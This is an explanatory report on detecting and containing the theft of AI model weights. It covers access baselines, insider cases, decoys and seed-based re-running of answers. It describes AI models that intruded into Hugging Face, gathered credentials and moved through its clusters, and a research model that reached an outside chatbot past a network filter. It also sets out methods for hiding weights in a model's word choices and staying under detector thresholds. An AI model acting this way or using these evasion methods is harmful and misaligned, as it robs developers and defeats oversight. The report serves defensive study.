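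Baselines for individual servers help most when the thief controls only a few of them. Demand rises and falls for all servers together, so comparing each one with the others removes most of the variation. Suppose a server that normally sends 100 MB a day varies by 20 MB relative to the rest. To limit a site with 10,000 servers to one false alarm in 1,000 days, each server can have only one in 10 million days. This stricter limit slows detection only modestly, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. A thief who adds 20 MB a day on one server triggers the alarm after 29 days on average, having taken 580 MB, which is less than 1 per cent of the smallest usable copy.

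As with egress caps, the defender also needs to watch the site's total outbound traffic, because a thief who controls every server can spread the leak evenly so that no single server stands out.

Customer accounts are harder to baseline because their usage varies widely and new accounts have no history. In the earlier calculation, the average user received 30 KB of text a day and heavy users about 36 MB, so a large download alone is weak evidence of theft. Employees' access to the weights is much easier to baseline. Most staff accounts never open the files, so a single read by one of them is worth an alert.

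### Insiders with permission

Reading the weights is normal for an insider who works with them, so the defender can look for reads without a matching task, work at odd hours, or access far beyond what colleagues in the same role use. These signs can also have innocent explanations. Suppose 2,000 employees have some access to sensitive systems, one of them is a thief, and a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest staff each month. Even if the detector always flags the thief, investigators will also have about 20 innocent suspects each month.

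If only 50 people have that access, the same detector flags an innocent person about once every two months. Restricting access therefore reduces the number of possible thieves and makes detection more reliable.

The best-documented insider case at an AI company concerns trade secrets rather than weights. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whose 500 documents were mentioned earlier, joined the company in 2019 and worked on the software of its AI data centres. The original indictment, as reported in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, alleged that he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The counts differ between stages of the case, as a later indictment alleged more than 1,000 files and prosecutors at the trial presented more than 2,000 pages.

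While he was copying the files, Ding discussed a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer, according to trial evidence reported in San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Prosecutors said that while Ding was promoting his company in China, an intern used Ding's badge at Google so that he would appear to be in the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

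The March 2024 indictment describes how Ding avoided notice and how Google found out. He pasted text from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded those instead of the original files. When Google noticed a further upload in early December 2023, Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google searched his past network activity only after learning, at the end of the month, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. The search found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, more than 19 months after the first one.

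Google therefore had the records it needed, but searched them only after a tip about something else. Monitoring transfer volume would have missed a few megabytes of text, but comparing records might have exposed him. Even when little data moves, it is suspicious if an employee's badge is scanned in California on a day they log in from China, or if they regularly upload documents to a personal account.

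An insider copying the 1 TB reference model over the same 346 days would have to move 2.9 GB a day. At that rate, CUSUM on the whole site's outflow takes an average of 388 days to raise an alarm, so the insider would probably finish before the alarm. Moving 2.9 GB a day would stand out against a baseline for one employee's uploads.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of all the espionage counts, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Chhabria found that prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. In his ruling, he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Atkins' *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal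 After IP Theft Trial* (2026), but it had gone unnoticed for a year and a half.

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison for the trade-secret thefts, fined him $25,000 and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

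### Decoy files and credentials

Nobody should normally open a decoy, such as the fake weights Anthropic planned to install, so the baseline for access is zero even for people with permission to read the real files. Security engineers call decoy data a honeytoken. Other examples are a password for an account that doesn't exist and a false entry in a database. The idea goes back at least to 2003, when Lance Spitzner suggested catching spies by putting fake emails in mailboxes, according to *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018), a survey of research on insider threats.

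Alerts from decoys are more reliable than those from volume tests, but some are still false. Backup programs, virus scanners and search tools open every file they can find, so the developer has to exempt them. An intruder who takes over the backup system can then read the decoys without setting off an alert.

The evidence that decoys catch insiders is thin. *WiP* (2024), a work-in-progress paper on layered deception, describes an experiment by Shabtai and colleagues in which students played bankers who approved loans. The students earned a commission for each loan they approved, and a larger one if they misused the data and sent the customer to a private lender. The researchers added fake applications designed to attract the larger commission. When the fakes made up 20 per cent of the list, they exposed all of the illicit referrals.

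That result probably doesn't carry over to model weights. The students were playing a role, the fakes were especially tempting, and a fifth of the list was fake. A dishonest banker picks from many similar applications, whereas a thief who wants one particular model may already know where it is. *Adversarial Reconnaissance Mitigation and Modeling* (2023) says that nobody had yet measured how well such decoys work against insiders, who are likely to know about them. The student experiment fills that gap only partly at best, because it didn't involve employees who knew their employer's security tools.

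Decoys should work better against an outsider who has to search for the weights. If a fifth of the files that look like weights are fake and the intruder opens ten at random, the chance of opening at least one decoy is 89 per cent. If only one in a hundred is fake, the chance falls to about 10 per cent, but an automated intruder that opens 300 files at that rate has a 95 per cent chance of opening a decoy.

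These figures assume that the intruder can't tell which files are fake. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on generating decoys, explains how attackers recognise fake credentials made from a template. Their format is right (they scored 0.842 for correct syntax, against 0.876 for *PHANTOM*'s own decoys), but their user names and settings are generic, whereas real ones reflect the organisation that uses them. Attackers can also tune scanners to pick out credentials that don't match the organisation's usual patterns.

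A fake weight file has to pass similar checks. It should be as large as the real one, have a plausible name and creation date, and contain numbers distributed like those in real weights. An abandoned early version of a model might work, if the developer doesn't mind losing it. Some document decoys contain a beacon that alerts the defender when someone opens them, but *WiP* notes that the alert may never be sent if the thief reads the file offline. For weights, the storage system's log of the read is a better alarm because it doesn't depend on what the thief does with the copy.

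### Correlated signals and the Hugging Face intrusion

One weak signal produces too many false alarms, but several together can be convincing. Suppose a new program, an unusual login and a connection to a new address each appear for harmless reasons on one server in a hundred each day. With 10,000 servers, each sign alone produces 100 false alarms a day. If the signs are independent, all three will appear on the same server by chance only about once in 100 days. But they often share a cause, such as a software update, so false alarms will be more frequent than that.

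Hugging Face caught its intruders, the OpenAI models described earlier, by combining signals in this way. The models stole no closed weights, but the incident has produced the most detailed public account of defenders detecting an automated intrusion.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company found the models. They entered through a malicious dataset that ran code on a machine for processing uploads, then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from the daily noise in its security alerts. The company wrote that correlating those signals exposed the intrusion.

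The detection worked, but slowly. The intruders carried out about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, from the morning of 9 July until 13 July, when the security team cut off their network access, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the IT company noze's summary of the later technical report. On the busiest day, a Saturday, they carried out 7,677 actions, or more than five a minute.

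Accounts differ on what caused the delay. noze writes that several security tools raised signals but nothing connected them while the attack was running. TryHackMe's *The Agent That Went Rogue*, a training exercise based on the incident, says the system did connect them but didn't raise the alert's priority or call the staff on duty. Hugging Face's own disclosure supports the second version. It says that correlating the signals led to the discovery, and one of the fixes it lists is that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

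In the reference case, a thief could take the full 1 TB file more than four times in four and a half days under a cap of 1 TB a day. With the answers compressed and the cap lowered to 90 GB a day, the thief could take about 405 GB in that time, which is less than half of the full file but more than five times the smallest usable copy. Hugging Face's intruders reached five datasets with solutions to cybersecurity tests. They were not after bulk data, and noze reports that flow records ruled out any bulk extraction.

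The volume of failed attempts made the successful ones harder to find. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that its staff had to correlate thousands of faint signals while the agent kept trying new routes. The intruders also sent commands through public websites for sharing text and files, and through datasets on Hugging Face itself. These sites have good reputations, so a filter that blocks known malicious addresses lets traffic to them through. An inference server has no reason to contact any of them, so a baseline of permitted destinations would flag the first connection.

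Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions, rebuild the timeline of the intrusion, list the credentials the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company said this took hours instead of the usual days. Some of the evidence was encoded. According to noze, the analysts found four times as many stolen secrets after reproducing the intruders' encoding key as they had with a simple search of the logs.

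Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis with leading commercial models (Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze), but their safety filters blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident.

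## Finding weights hidden in the model's answers

Volume tests and access baselines miss a thief who hides the weights in the wording of the model's answers without changing the amount of traffic. A developer can block, cap or inspect almost every other route out of an inference server, but it has to let the answers out because customers pay for them. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) notes that a developer can monitor this channel and limit its rate but cannot close it completely.

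Every altered answer matches a logged request, has a normal length and goes to a paying customer, so the record-keeping described earlier shows nothing wrong.

### Filters that read only the text

The simplest defence is a pattern filter, a program that searches answers for long strings of digits or other obvious codes. It stops a thief who sends the weights as plain numbers, but Rinberg and colleagues point out that a thief can get past it by turning the numbers into words or spreading the bits over many tokens.

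A perplexity filter is harder to evade. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives each token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. Weights written directly as tokens are gibberish, with a perplexity in the tens of thousands or more. In *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024), Adam Karvonen proposed running a small language model over everything that leaves the inference servers, and blocking or flagging any text whose perplexity is too high. The filter could check stored copies, so users would not have to wait for it, and it could make many mistakes and still be useful. Karvonen calculated that even if 1 GB a day went out unfiltered, a thief would need 2,000 days to take a 2 TB model.

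A language model makes it fairly easy to disguise terabytes of weights as natural language, which he expected to be extremely hard. When a model writes, several next words are often about equally good, so a thief's program can choose one to encode a 0 and another to encode a 1. A more efficient program encrypts the weights, then uses the model's own probabilities to turn the random-looking bits into fluent text, as the text decoder described earlier does. The resulting answers have the same statistics as ordinary ones, including normal perplexity.

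The number of hidden bits per token can then come close to the entropy of the model's choices. If that entropy is one bit per token, the 250 billion tokens that the reference servers send each day can carry about 31 GB, and stealing the 1 TB model takes 32 days. A perplexity filter would therefore lengthen the theft from a day to a month without raising an alarm.

### Re-running an answer with its seed

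For each position in an answer, a model scores every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program picks one using those scores and random numbers generated from the sampling seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can work out which token the program should have picked, and Rinberg and colleagues use this to check answers.

The gateway between the servers and the users logs each prompt, answer and seed, along with the versions of the model and the code. A separate verification server, which runs a trusted copy of the model, draws a secret random sample from the log. It feeds each sampled prompt and its answer through the model in a single pass. This is typically three to ten times faster than generating the answer, because the model can process all the positions at once. At each position the server recreates the random numbers from the seed, works out which token they select,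 and scores how plausible the logged token is by comparison. It flags implausible tokens for the security team.

The server checks each token using the words the user actually received as context. If it generated its own answer instead, a single difference, such as "the cat sat beside" for "the cat sat on", would change everything that followed and make the rest of the comparison useless.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues developed the scoring method in *DiFR* (2025) for a common way of sampling. In this kind of sampling, the program adds a separate random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest sum. The invented numbers below show how it works at one position.

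| Next word | Model's score | Probability | Random number from the seed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 5.0 | 55% | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| beside | 4.6 | 37% | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| under | 3.1 | 8% | 0.7 | 3.8 |

With this seed, an honest server sends "beside". Suppose a thief's program sends "on" because the next hidden bit is a 0. A perplexity filter doesn't flag "on", because it is the most likely word in the list. The verification server calculates that "on" fell 1.4 points short of "beside", and this gap is the token's score. The gap for "beside" would be zero.

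Karvonen and colleagues also showed that a thief can easily fool a test that ignores the seed. They ran a model with its weights cut to four bits and adjusted its sampling temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, until its answers were on average exactly as surprising as the original model's. A detector that measured only surprise did little better than guessing, while the one that used the seed could still distinguish the two models.

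Other ways of checking a model's work are less suitable for this problem. Cryptographic proofs would show that a server ran the right computation without anyone repeating it, but one recent system takes about 44 minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. A server can also send compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations with each answer. These fingerprints confirm that the model could have processed the text, but a thief can write any text, run it through the model and attach genuine fingerprints.

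### How many answers to check

The verification server can catch a careless thief by checking few answers. If a thief altered one answer in a hundred, a random sample of 460 would have a 99 per cent chance of containing at least one altered answer, and a sample of 12,460 would have the same chance of containing at least a hundred.

A thief who hides the full 16 bits in every token fits about 1 KB into a 500-token answer and needs 72 million answers to send the 72 GB copy. Suppose the defender re-runs one in 100,000 of the roughly 500 million answers that the reference servers send each day, or 5,000 a day. About 720 of the thief's answers would fall into the sample, the first of them after around 100 MB had left. A more careful thief hides less in each answer and has to alter many more answers. The sample then contains more altered answers, but each is weaker evidence.

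The thief must not be able to predict which answers will be sampled. If he could, he would send those unaltered and hide data in the rest.

The same check also finds ordinary faults, which gives developers another reason to run it. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the model from picking the most likely tokens and made it put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

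### Why honest re-runs differ

Re-running an honest answer does not always give exactly the same tokens. If it did, the check would expose a thief who changed even one. The tokens can differ because computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the total. With numbers rounded to three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor (GPU) running a language model adds up enormous numbers of products, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests it is handling. The tokens' scores shift slightly as a result, and when the top two are almost tied, this can change which one is chosen.

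These differences are rare but persistent. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, with no randomness in the sampling, and produced 80 different answers. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini one prompt 1,000 times with a fixed seed and charted where the answers diverged. About 95 per cent of the points on the chart had a single continuation, and nearly all the others had two. When they repeated the experiment with a small Llama model on their own machine, 99.8 per cent of points had a single continuation. In the DiFR tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched when the model was re-run, and where they didn't, there were usually only two or three candidates.

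How much noise the defender has to tolerate depends on how closely the verification server resembles the machines it checks. The figures below come from Karvonen and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters.

| What produced the answers | Gap at the 99th percentile of tokens |
|---|---|
| Same type of GPU and same software as the checker | 0.00 |
| Older type of GPU, same software | 0.61 |
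| Same type of GPU, different software | 2.26 |
| Model cut to four bits | 1.35 |
| Wrong seed | 4.27 |

An honest server with different software scored worse on this measure than one running a degraded model. A developer that uses a mix of chips and software therefore needs matching verification machines for each combination, or must accept more noise, which lets a thief hide more data in the model's answers.

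Engineers can remove much of the variation with software that always adds numbers in the same order, but only if the answer is generated and checked on the same kind of chip with the same program. The developer would still have to re-run answers to find altered ones, but any mismatch would then be suspicious.

The remaining noise gives the thief a small hidden channel. When two tokens are nearly tied, an honest server might send either, so the thief can encode one bit by choosing between them. If one token in 20 is a near-tie, the channel carries 0.05 bits per token, compared with about 16 if the thief could send any token.

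### A limit on hidden bits

Rinberg and colleagues model the problem as a game so that they can prove a limit for every possible hiding method instead of testing a few. The attacker has one accomplice on the server and one outside, who agree on a method beforehand. The accomplice on the server then receives a seed and a random string of bits that represents the weights. He writes an answer, and a warden who knows the seed inspects it. The attacker wins if the warden doesn't flag the answer and the outside accomplice reconstructs the whole string from it. The defence is good if the warden rarely flags honest answers and the attacker wins hardly more often than he would by guessing the string.

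The proof is a counting argument. If only eight different answers to a prompt would pass inspection, the choice among them can convey at most three bits, whatever code is used. At 0.08 bits per token, a 500-token answer can carry at most 40 bits, or five bytes.

The warden in the paper sorts tokens into three classes. A token is safe if honest inference, with its normal noise, could plausibly have produced it under the seed. An implausible token is suspicious if it is among the model's eight or so most likely tokens for that position, and dangerous if it ranks lower. A suspicious token can carry at most three bits, since the thief has only eight to choose from, while a dangerous one can carry the full 16.

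Rinberg and colleagues measured how much room this leaves for hidden data on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. Each model wrote up to 500 tokens in response to each of 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The earlier figure of less than 0.5 per cent, which slows a thief down more than 200 times, comes from the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Longer prompts of up to 12,000 tokens made the result slightly worse.

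Rinberg and colleagues measured honest answers to ordinary prompts, but a thief would look for prompts that produce as many near-ties as possible. The researchers call the effect of such prompts an open question, so the 0.5 per cent is an estimate for normal traffic. In other respects the limit favours the thief, because it assumes that his accomplice outside knows the model's exact probabilities and the seed. This assumption is more plausible than it sounds, because the accomplice may have a smaller model that the thief stole earlier, or may have distilled a copy that is accurate for a few chosen prompts.

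Keeping the seed from the accomplice would greatly narrow the channel, provided the thief's program cannot read the random numbers in advance. Suppose again that one token in 20 is a near-tie between two words. Without the seed, the accomplice cannot tell which tokens those are, and every other word looks random to him. A program that can read the coming random numbers can plan around this and still send close to 0.05 bits per token. Rinberg and colleagues therefore suggest that a trusted machine release each random number only after the server has committed to the previous token. The standard formula for a noisy channel then gives about 0.002 bits per token. Their printed formula gives 0.71 because it treats a random word as always wrong, but with two candidates a random word is right half the time.

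### What the limit depends on

The check is useless if the thief also controls the verification server, the log or the seeds. The verification server is itself a target because it holds a full copy of the weights. But it is easier to protect than an inference server because it can run slowly and only has to send out verdicts. A developer can therefore cap its outgoing data very tightly or keep it almost entirely off the network. If intruders may already have changed the current software, the developer can check answers with a version from before the break-in.

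The log has to be complete and tamper-proof. If the server could send one answer and log another, the verification server would approve the logged answer without checking the one that was sent.

Seeds are easier to overlook, but a thief who can choose them can leak weights without altering any tokens. His program generates 16 answers to the same question, each with a different seed, and sends the one that happens to encode the four bits he wants, so every token passes the check. Rinberg and colleagues are inconsistent here, because their threat model lets outside users set the seed while their appendix on trust requires that no attacker can influence it. The appendix's requirement has to hold, so seeds should come from a trusted machine, and the developer should limit and record retries.

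Many companies speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. Neither Rinberg and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues tested their methods on it. To re-run such an answer, the verification server would need both models and a record of how each token was produced. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, so many positions would have more than one legitimate token, giving the thief more to choose from.

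### How false alarms pile up

Rinberg and colleagues give two different false-positive rates. The abstract gives a rate below 10⁻² (1 per cent), and the list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent (one token in 10,000). The smaller figure is almost certainly correct, because the captions in the paper's appendix give the rate as a percentage of honest tokens. Also, at a rate of 1 per cent, more than 99 per cent of honest 500-token answers would contain a flagged token, which would make the scheme useless.

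Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' results also fit the smaller figure. They applied the three-class rule to honest answers from Llama-3.2-3B and raised an alarm at the first dangerous token. Of 1,000 random streams of 250 answers, 98.4 per cent set off the alarm. That is the rate one would expect if about four of the 250 answers in the pool contained a dangerous token. If those four answers contained one each, dangerous tokens would make up 0.008 per cent of the tokens in the pool.

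Even a rate this low is too high for an alarm that goes off at the first flag. At 0.01 per cent per token, a single honest answer of 500 tokens has a 5 per cent chance of containing a false flag. The chance rises to 39 per cent for ten answers and 92 per cent for fifty. 250 answers contain 125,000 tokens and an average of 12.5 false flags, and the chance that they contain none is about four in a million. A defender who re-runs 5,000 answers a day would get an average of 250 false flags a day.

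The alarm also failed to detect an attack that hid 0.10 to 0.18 bits in each token. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested it on 1,000 streams per model, and it never went off. The attacker's program always sent one of the model's most likely tokens, so the rule classified them as suspicious at worst. Honest sampling, by contrast, occasionally picks an unlikely token, which the rule classifies as dangerous if a re-run disagrees.

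That attack carried up to about 1 per cent of what the tokens could hold, twice the limit that Rinberg and colleagues calculated. Their limit of 0.5 per cent therefore holds only if the defender also counts suspicious tokens and reacts when there are too many. Rinberg and colleagues recommend combining the scores of many tokens but leave the method to the developer.

### Adding up weak evidence

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues designed a test that collects evidence across answers and can run for as long as the defender likes. Depending on the model, between 41 and 87 per cent of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, so besides counting mismatches, the test considers how far the token selected by the seed was ahead of the runner-up. Rounding can easily reverse a near-tie but seldom reverses a clear lead, so a mismatch is much more suspicious when the lead was clear.

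The test applies seven yes-or-no checks to each answer. The first is whether the answer contains any mismatch. The other six are whether it contains a mismatch where the lead was above a certain size, and this size increases from one check to the next. The defender first measures how often honest answers give a yes on each check, then adds a safety margin because the sample is limited.

The test then works like a gambler betting that the server is dishonest. For each question, the gambler starts with a stake of 1. A yes raises the stake and a no shrinks it, by amounts that keep the average stake at 1 if the server is honest. Suppose 10 per cent of honest answers give a yes. With the largest bet the method allows, a yes multiplies the stake by 5.5 and a no halves it, so the average result is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1. If a thief's answers give a yes every time, five of them raise the stake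 to about 5,000.

The alarm goes off when the average of the seven stakes reaches 200. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 shows that a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever multiplying his stake by 200. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 1 in 200 for the chance that the honest rates are higher than the safety margin covers. Together, these two limits keep the probability of any false alarm at or below 1 per cent, however long the monitoring continues.

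The table shows how the test performed against two kinds of thief, using streams of 250 answers. The first doesn't know the seed and chooses between tokens that the model rates about equally, so many of his choices contradict the seed by a wide margin. The second knows the seed and uses it to change a token only where the second-ranked token scores almost as high as the first.

| Model | Thief without the seed: median answers before the alarm | Thief with the seed: share of streams caught, by hidden bits per token |
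|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% at 0.007, 46% at 0.018, 100% at 0.036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 6% at 0.010, 100% at 0.026, 100% at 0.047 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% at 0.010, 0% at 0.024, 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% at 0.007, 0% at 0.017, 0% at 0.030 |

The test caught the thief who lacked the seed in every stream and raised no false alarms on honest streams. Against the thief who had the seed, it did well on the first two models but almost entirely failed on the other two, which are mixture-of-experts models. These send each token through only a few of their many parts, and a tiny rounding difference may change which parts handle a token. They also produced more mismatches in honest streams at points where one token had a clear lead. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to show that the mixture-of-experts design caused the failure.

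A large developer could probably make the test more sensitive by measuring the honest rates on more answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used only 125 per model, so the safety margins are wide. If none of the 125 gives a yes to a question, the test still has to allow for an honest rate of up to 5.6 per cent, and a thief can stay below that. With 12,500 honest answers and still no yes, the allowance would fall to 0.06 per cent.

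The guarantee holds only if the defender measures the honest rates while no theft is under way, as with a traffic baseline, and repeats the measurement whenever the hardware, the software or the mix of prompts changes. The experiment also made detection easier by hiding data in every answer in the attack streams. A thief who altered one answer in a hundred would barely change the rates in a sample from the whole site.

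As with volume tests, running a separate test for each server would concentrate the evidence but require a higher alarm level. With 10,000 servers, the level would have to rise from 200 to 2 million, so detecting a steady attack would take about three times as many answers.

### Compressed weights and small secrets

In the reference case, a channel of 0.5 per cent carries 5 GB a day, so stealing the 1 TB file takes 200 days, as calculated earlier. If the thief first compresses the weights by a factor of 16, 62.5 GB has to leave and the theft takes about 12 days. Both figures are based on two bytes per token. If the 1 TB of daily output is plain text at four bytes per token, it contains half as many tokens and each theft takes twice as long.

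As with data hidden in timing, a thief can achieve these times only if he records all the outgoing traffic. A thief who uses customer accounts gets only the answers to his own questions.

| Share of answers the thief receives | Hidden data per day | Full 1 TB file | Copy compressed 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 GB | 200 days | 12.5 days |
| One tenth | 500 MB | 5.5 years | 125 days |
| One hundredth | 50 MB | 55 years | 3.4 years |

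The sequential test lowers the rate further on some models. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried rates up to 0.030 bits per token, and the highest went undetected for 250 answers. A thief who could sustain that rate in every answer would move 1.9 GB a day and have the compressed copy in 33 days.

Compressing the answers, as described earlier, reduces the number of bytes that leave but not the amount of data a thief can hide in them. The thief hides data in the choice of tokens, and users still receive the same number of tokens. A developer who has cut the daily cap from 1 TB to 90 GB could therefore still lose up to 5 GB a day through this hidden channel.

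The thief's accomplice also has to decode what he receives. In Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' attacks, he needs the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some companies supply along with the text. Anthropic's interface doesn't provide them, and Google is withdrawing them for its Gemini 3 models. Withholding these probabilities blocks these attacks, but a thief could switch to a slower code that uses only the text.

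None of this protects a small secret. At the full 5 GB a day, a thief could send the 100 MB adapter from the earlier example in half an hour. A 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 30 answers at 0.030 bits per token, a rate that the sequential test failed to detect. At one bit per token, the thief could put the whole key into a single natural-looking answer. Re-running that answer would probably expose him, since Karvonen and colleagues could recognise a wrong seed almost perfectly from 100 tokens. But if the defender re-runs only one answer in 100,000, that answer will almost certainly not be checked.

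A thief can smuggle out private prompts, passwords and a few lines of research code in the same way, because they are small enough. An encryption key is also small, and it can give the thief all the weights. Rinberg and colleagues describe a thief who copies an encrypted backup of the weights from a less closely guarded storage system and then needs only the key from the main servers. Changing the key does not help, because the old one still opens the stolen copy. The developer therefore has to keep backup keys where an inference server can never read them.

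## From alarm to cut-off

After an alarm goes off, data keeps leaving until someone closes the route. Containment time runs from the first stolen byte to the last and has four parts. The first, detection, ends with the alarm. In the second, triage, someone checks whether the alarm could be real and how urgent it is. The third is the decision, in which a person or program with the authority to act chooses what to shut down. The fourth, execution, lasts from that order until the outflow stops.

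### What each delay costs

The amount of data stolen during a delay is the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of outflow. Under a cap of 1 TB a day, a thief who takes over the reference servers' whole line gets 694 MB a minute, or about 42 GB an hour. The reference model takes up 62.5 GB when compressed by a factor of 16, so the thief has a complete copy after 90 minutes.

On an uncapped link of 100 gigabits per second, the same copy leaves in five seconds, which is too little time for anyone to triage an alarm. A defender who needs 35 seconds to carry out a cut-off order loses about 440 GB in that time.

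In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading American company's best model. An AI system that monitors the company's traffic detects an unusual transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House, but the theft is already complete. The story isn't evidence of how likely such a theft is, but this order of events is plausible on a fast link. If a transfer takes only minutes, executives can't learn of it and discuss it in time to stop it, so the company would need a tighter cap or a monitoring system that can close the link itself.

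An incident at OpenAI shows how long the later stages can take. In September 2026, a research model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the filter on its internet address look-ups. The model stole no weights, but Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports the response times OpenAI published. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff were unsure whether it was supposed to stop, and someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours later.

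The table shows what a thief could have taken from the reference servers in the same time. The last column uses the lower cap a developer could set after compressing its answers.

| Stage | Time | Loss at 1 TB a day | Loss at 90 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 15 minutes | 10.4 GB | 0.9 GB |
| Wait for a reviewer | 3 minutes | 2.1 GB | 0.2 GB |
| Triage, decision and execution | 2.5 hours | 104 GB | 9.4 GB |
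| Total | 2 hours 48 minutes | 117 GB | 10.5 GB |

At 1 TB a day, the thief would have finished the 62.5 GB copy 72 minutes after the reviewer opened the alert. An automatic stop triggered by the alert would have taken 35 seconds to work and limited the loss to about 11 GB. Most of the avoidable loss came from the time taken to decide, and a faster monitor would have made little difference.

Detection can take seconds when a thief fills the whole line, because users' requests start to fail. But a full line looks like a surge in demand to the engineers on duty, who usually respond by adding capacity, and that would speed up the theft. The developer should send every full-line alert to the security team as well as the engineers, and require the security team's consent before anyone raises a cap. It should also run volume tests on per-minute counts, since a test on daily totals may not raise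 an alarm until long after a 90-minute theft has finished.

### Triage

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the third revision of the US standards agency's guide, suggests ranking incidents by factors such as how critical the asset is, what stage the attack has reached and whether the organisation could recover, and advises against handling them in the order they arrive. Nobody can recall stolen weights, so a possible theft should almost always be handled first.

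Staff can't examine every alert with equal care. Anthropic's February report describes an AI monitor that checked a sample of actions by the company's coding agents and flagged about 10,000 actions a week. A second model discarded common false positives, and a third step summarised the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. That system looked for agents that had already misbehaved, and a team watching for weight theft would need a much shorter queue of alerts.

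Frequent false alarms also make people careless. Anthropic's employees usually see unfamiliar commands from a coding agent before the agent runs them, but the company found this review weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. It thought this was probably because almost none of the commands were malicious.

A reviewer can work faster if the alert arrives with the evidence attached. For weights, the evidence is the number of bytes not accounted for in the log of answers, where they went, which accounts recently read the files, and whether anyone approved a transfer. If the reviewer spends 15 minutes looking these up by hand, 10 GB can leave at the full rate. An automated intruder can also use that time to prepare other ways out. At the pace of the Hugging Face intruders' busiest day, it could take 80 more actions.

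### How likely an alarm is to be real

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when thefts are rare. Suppose a theft is under way on one day in 10,000, the detector catches 95 per cent of thefts, and it raises one false alarm per 1,000 days. Over 10,000 days, or about 27 years, the defender can expect 0.95 real alarms and 10 false ones. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore 0.95 / (0.95 + 10), or about 9 per cent.

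That figure depends heavily on how common thefts are, which nobody knows. If thefts happened on one day in 1,000, about half of all alarms would be real. Staff who already know of an intruder elsewhere in the network, or have been warned by an intelligence agency, should therefore take the same alarm much more seriously.

A second signal can show whether a theft is under way faster than a longer look at the first. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. After the alarm, the odds of a theft are about 0.095 to 1. Suppose the reviewer then finds a read of the weight files that matches no server start. Suppose also that such reads occur in half of all thefts but on only one in 100 days without a theft. The finding is then 50 times as likely if there is a theft, so the odds rise 50-fold, to 4.75 to 1, a probability of 83 per cent.

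The reviewer may instead find an approved transfer that accounts for the data. If 80 per cent of false alarms have such an approval and a thief could fake one in 5 per cent of cases, the odds of theft fall by a factor of 16, and the probability drops to 0.6 per cent. Calling the person who approved the transfer could lower it further, provided the reviewer doesn't take the phone number from a system the intruder may control.

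The multiplication is again valid only if the signals are independent, but an engineer who moves a model to a new cluster without recording the move can cause both the unusual traffic and the unmatched read.

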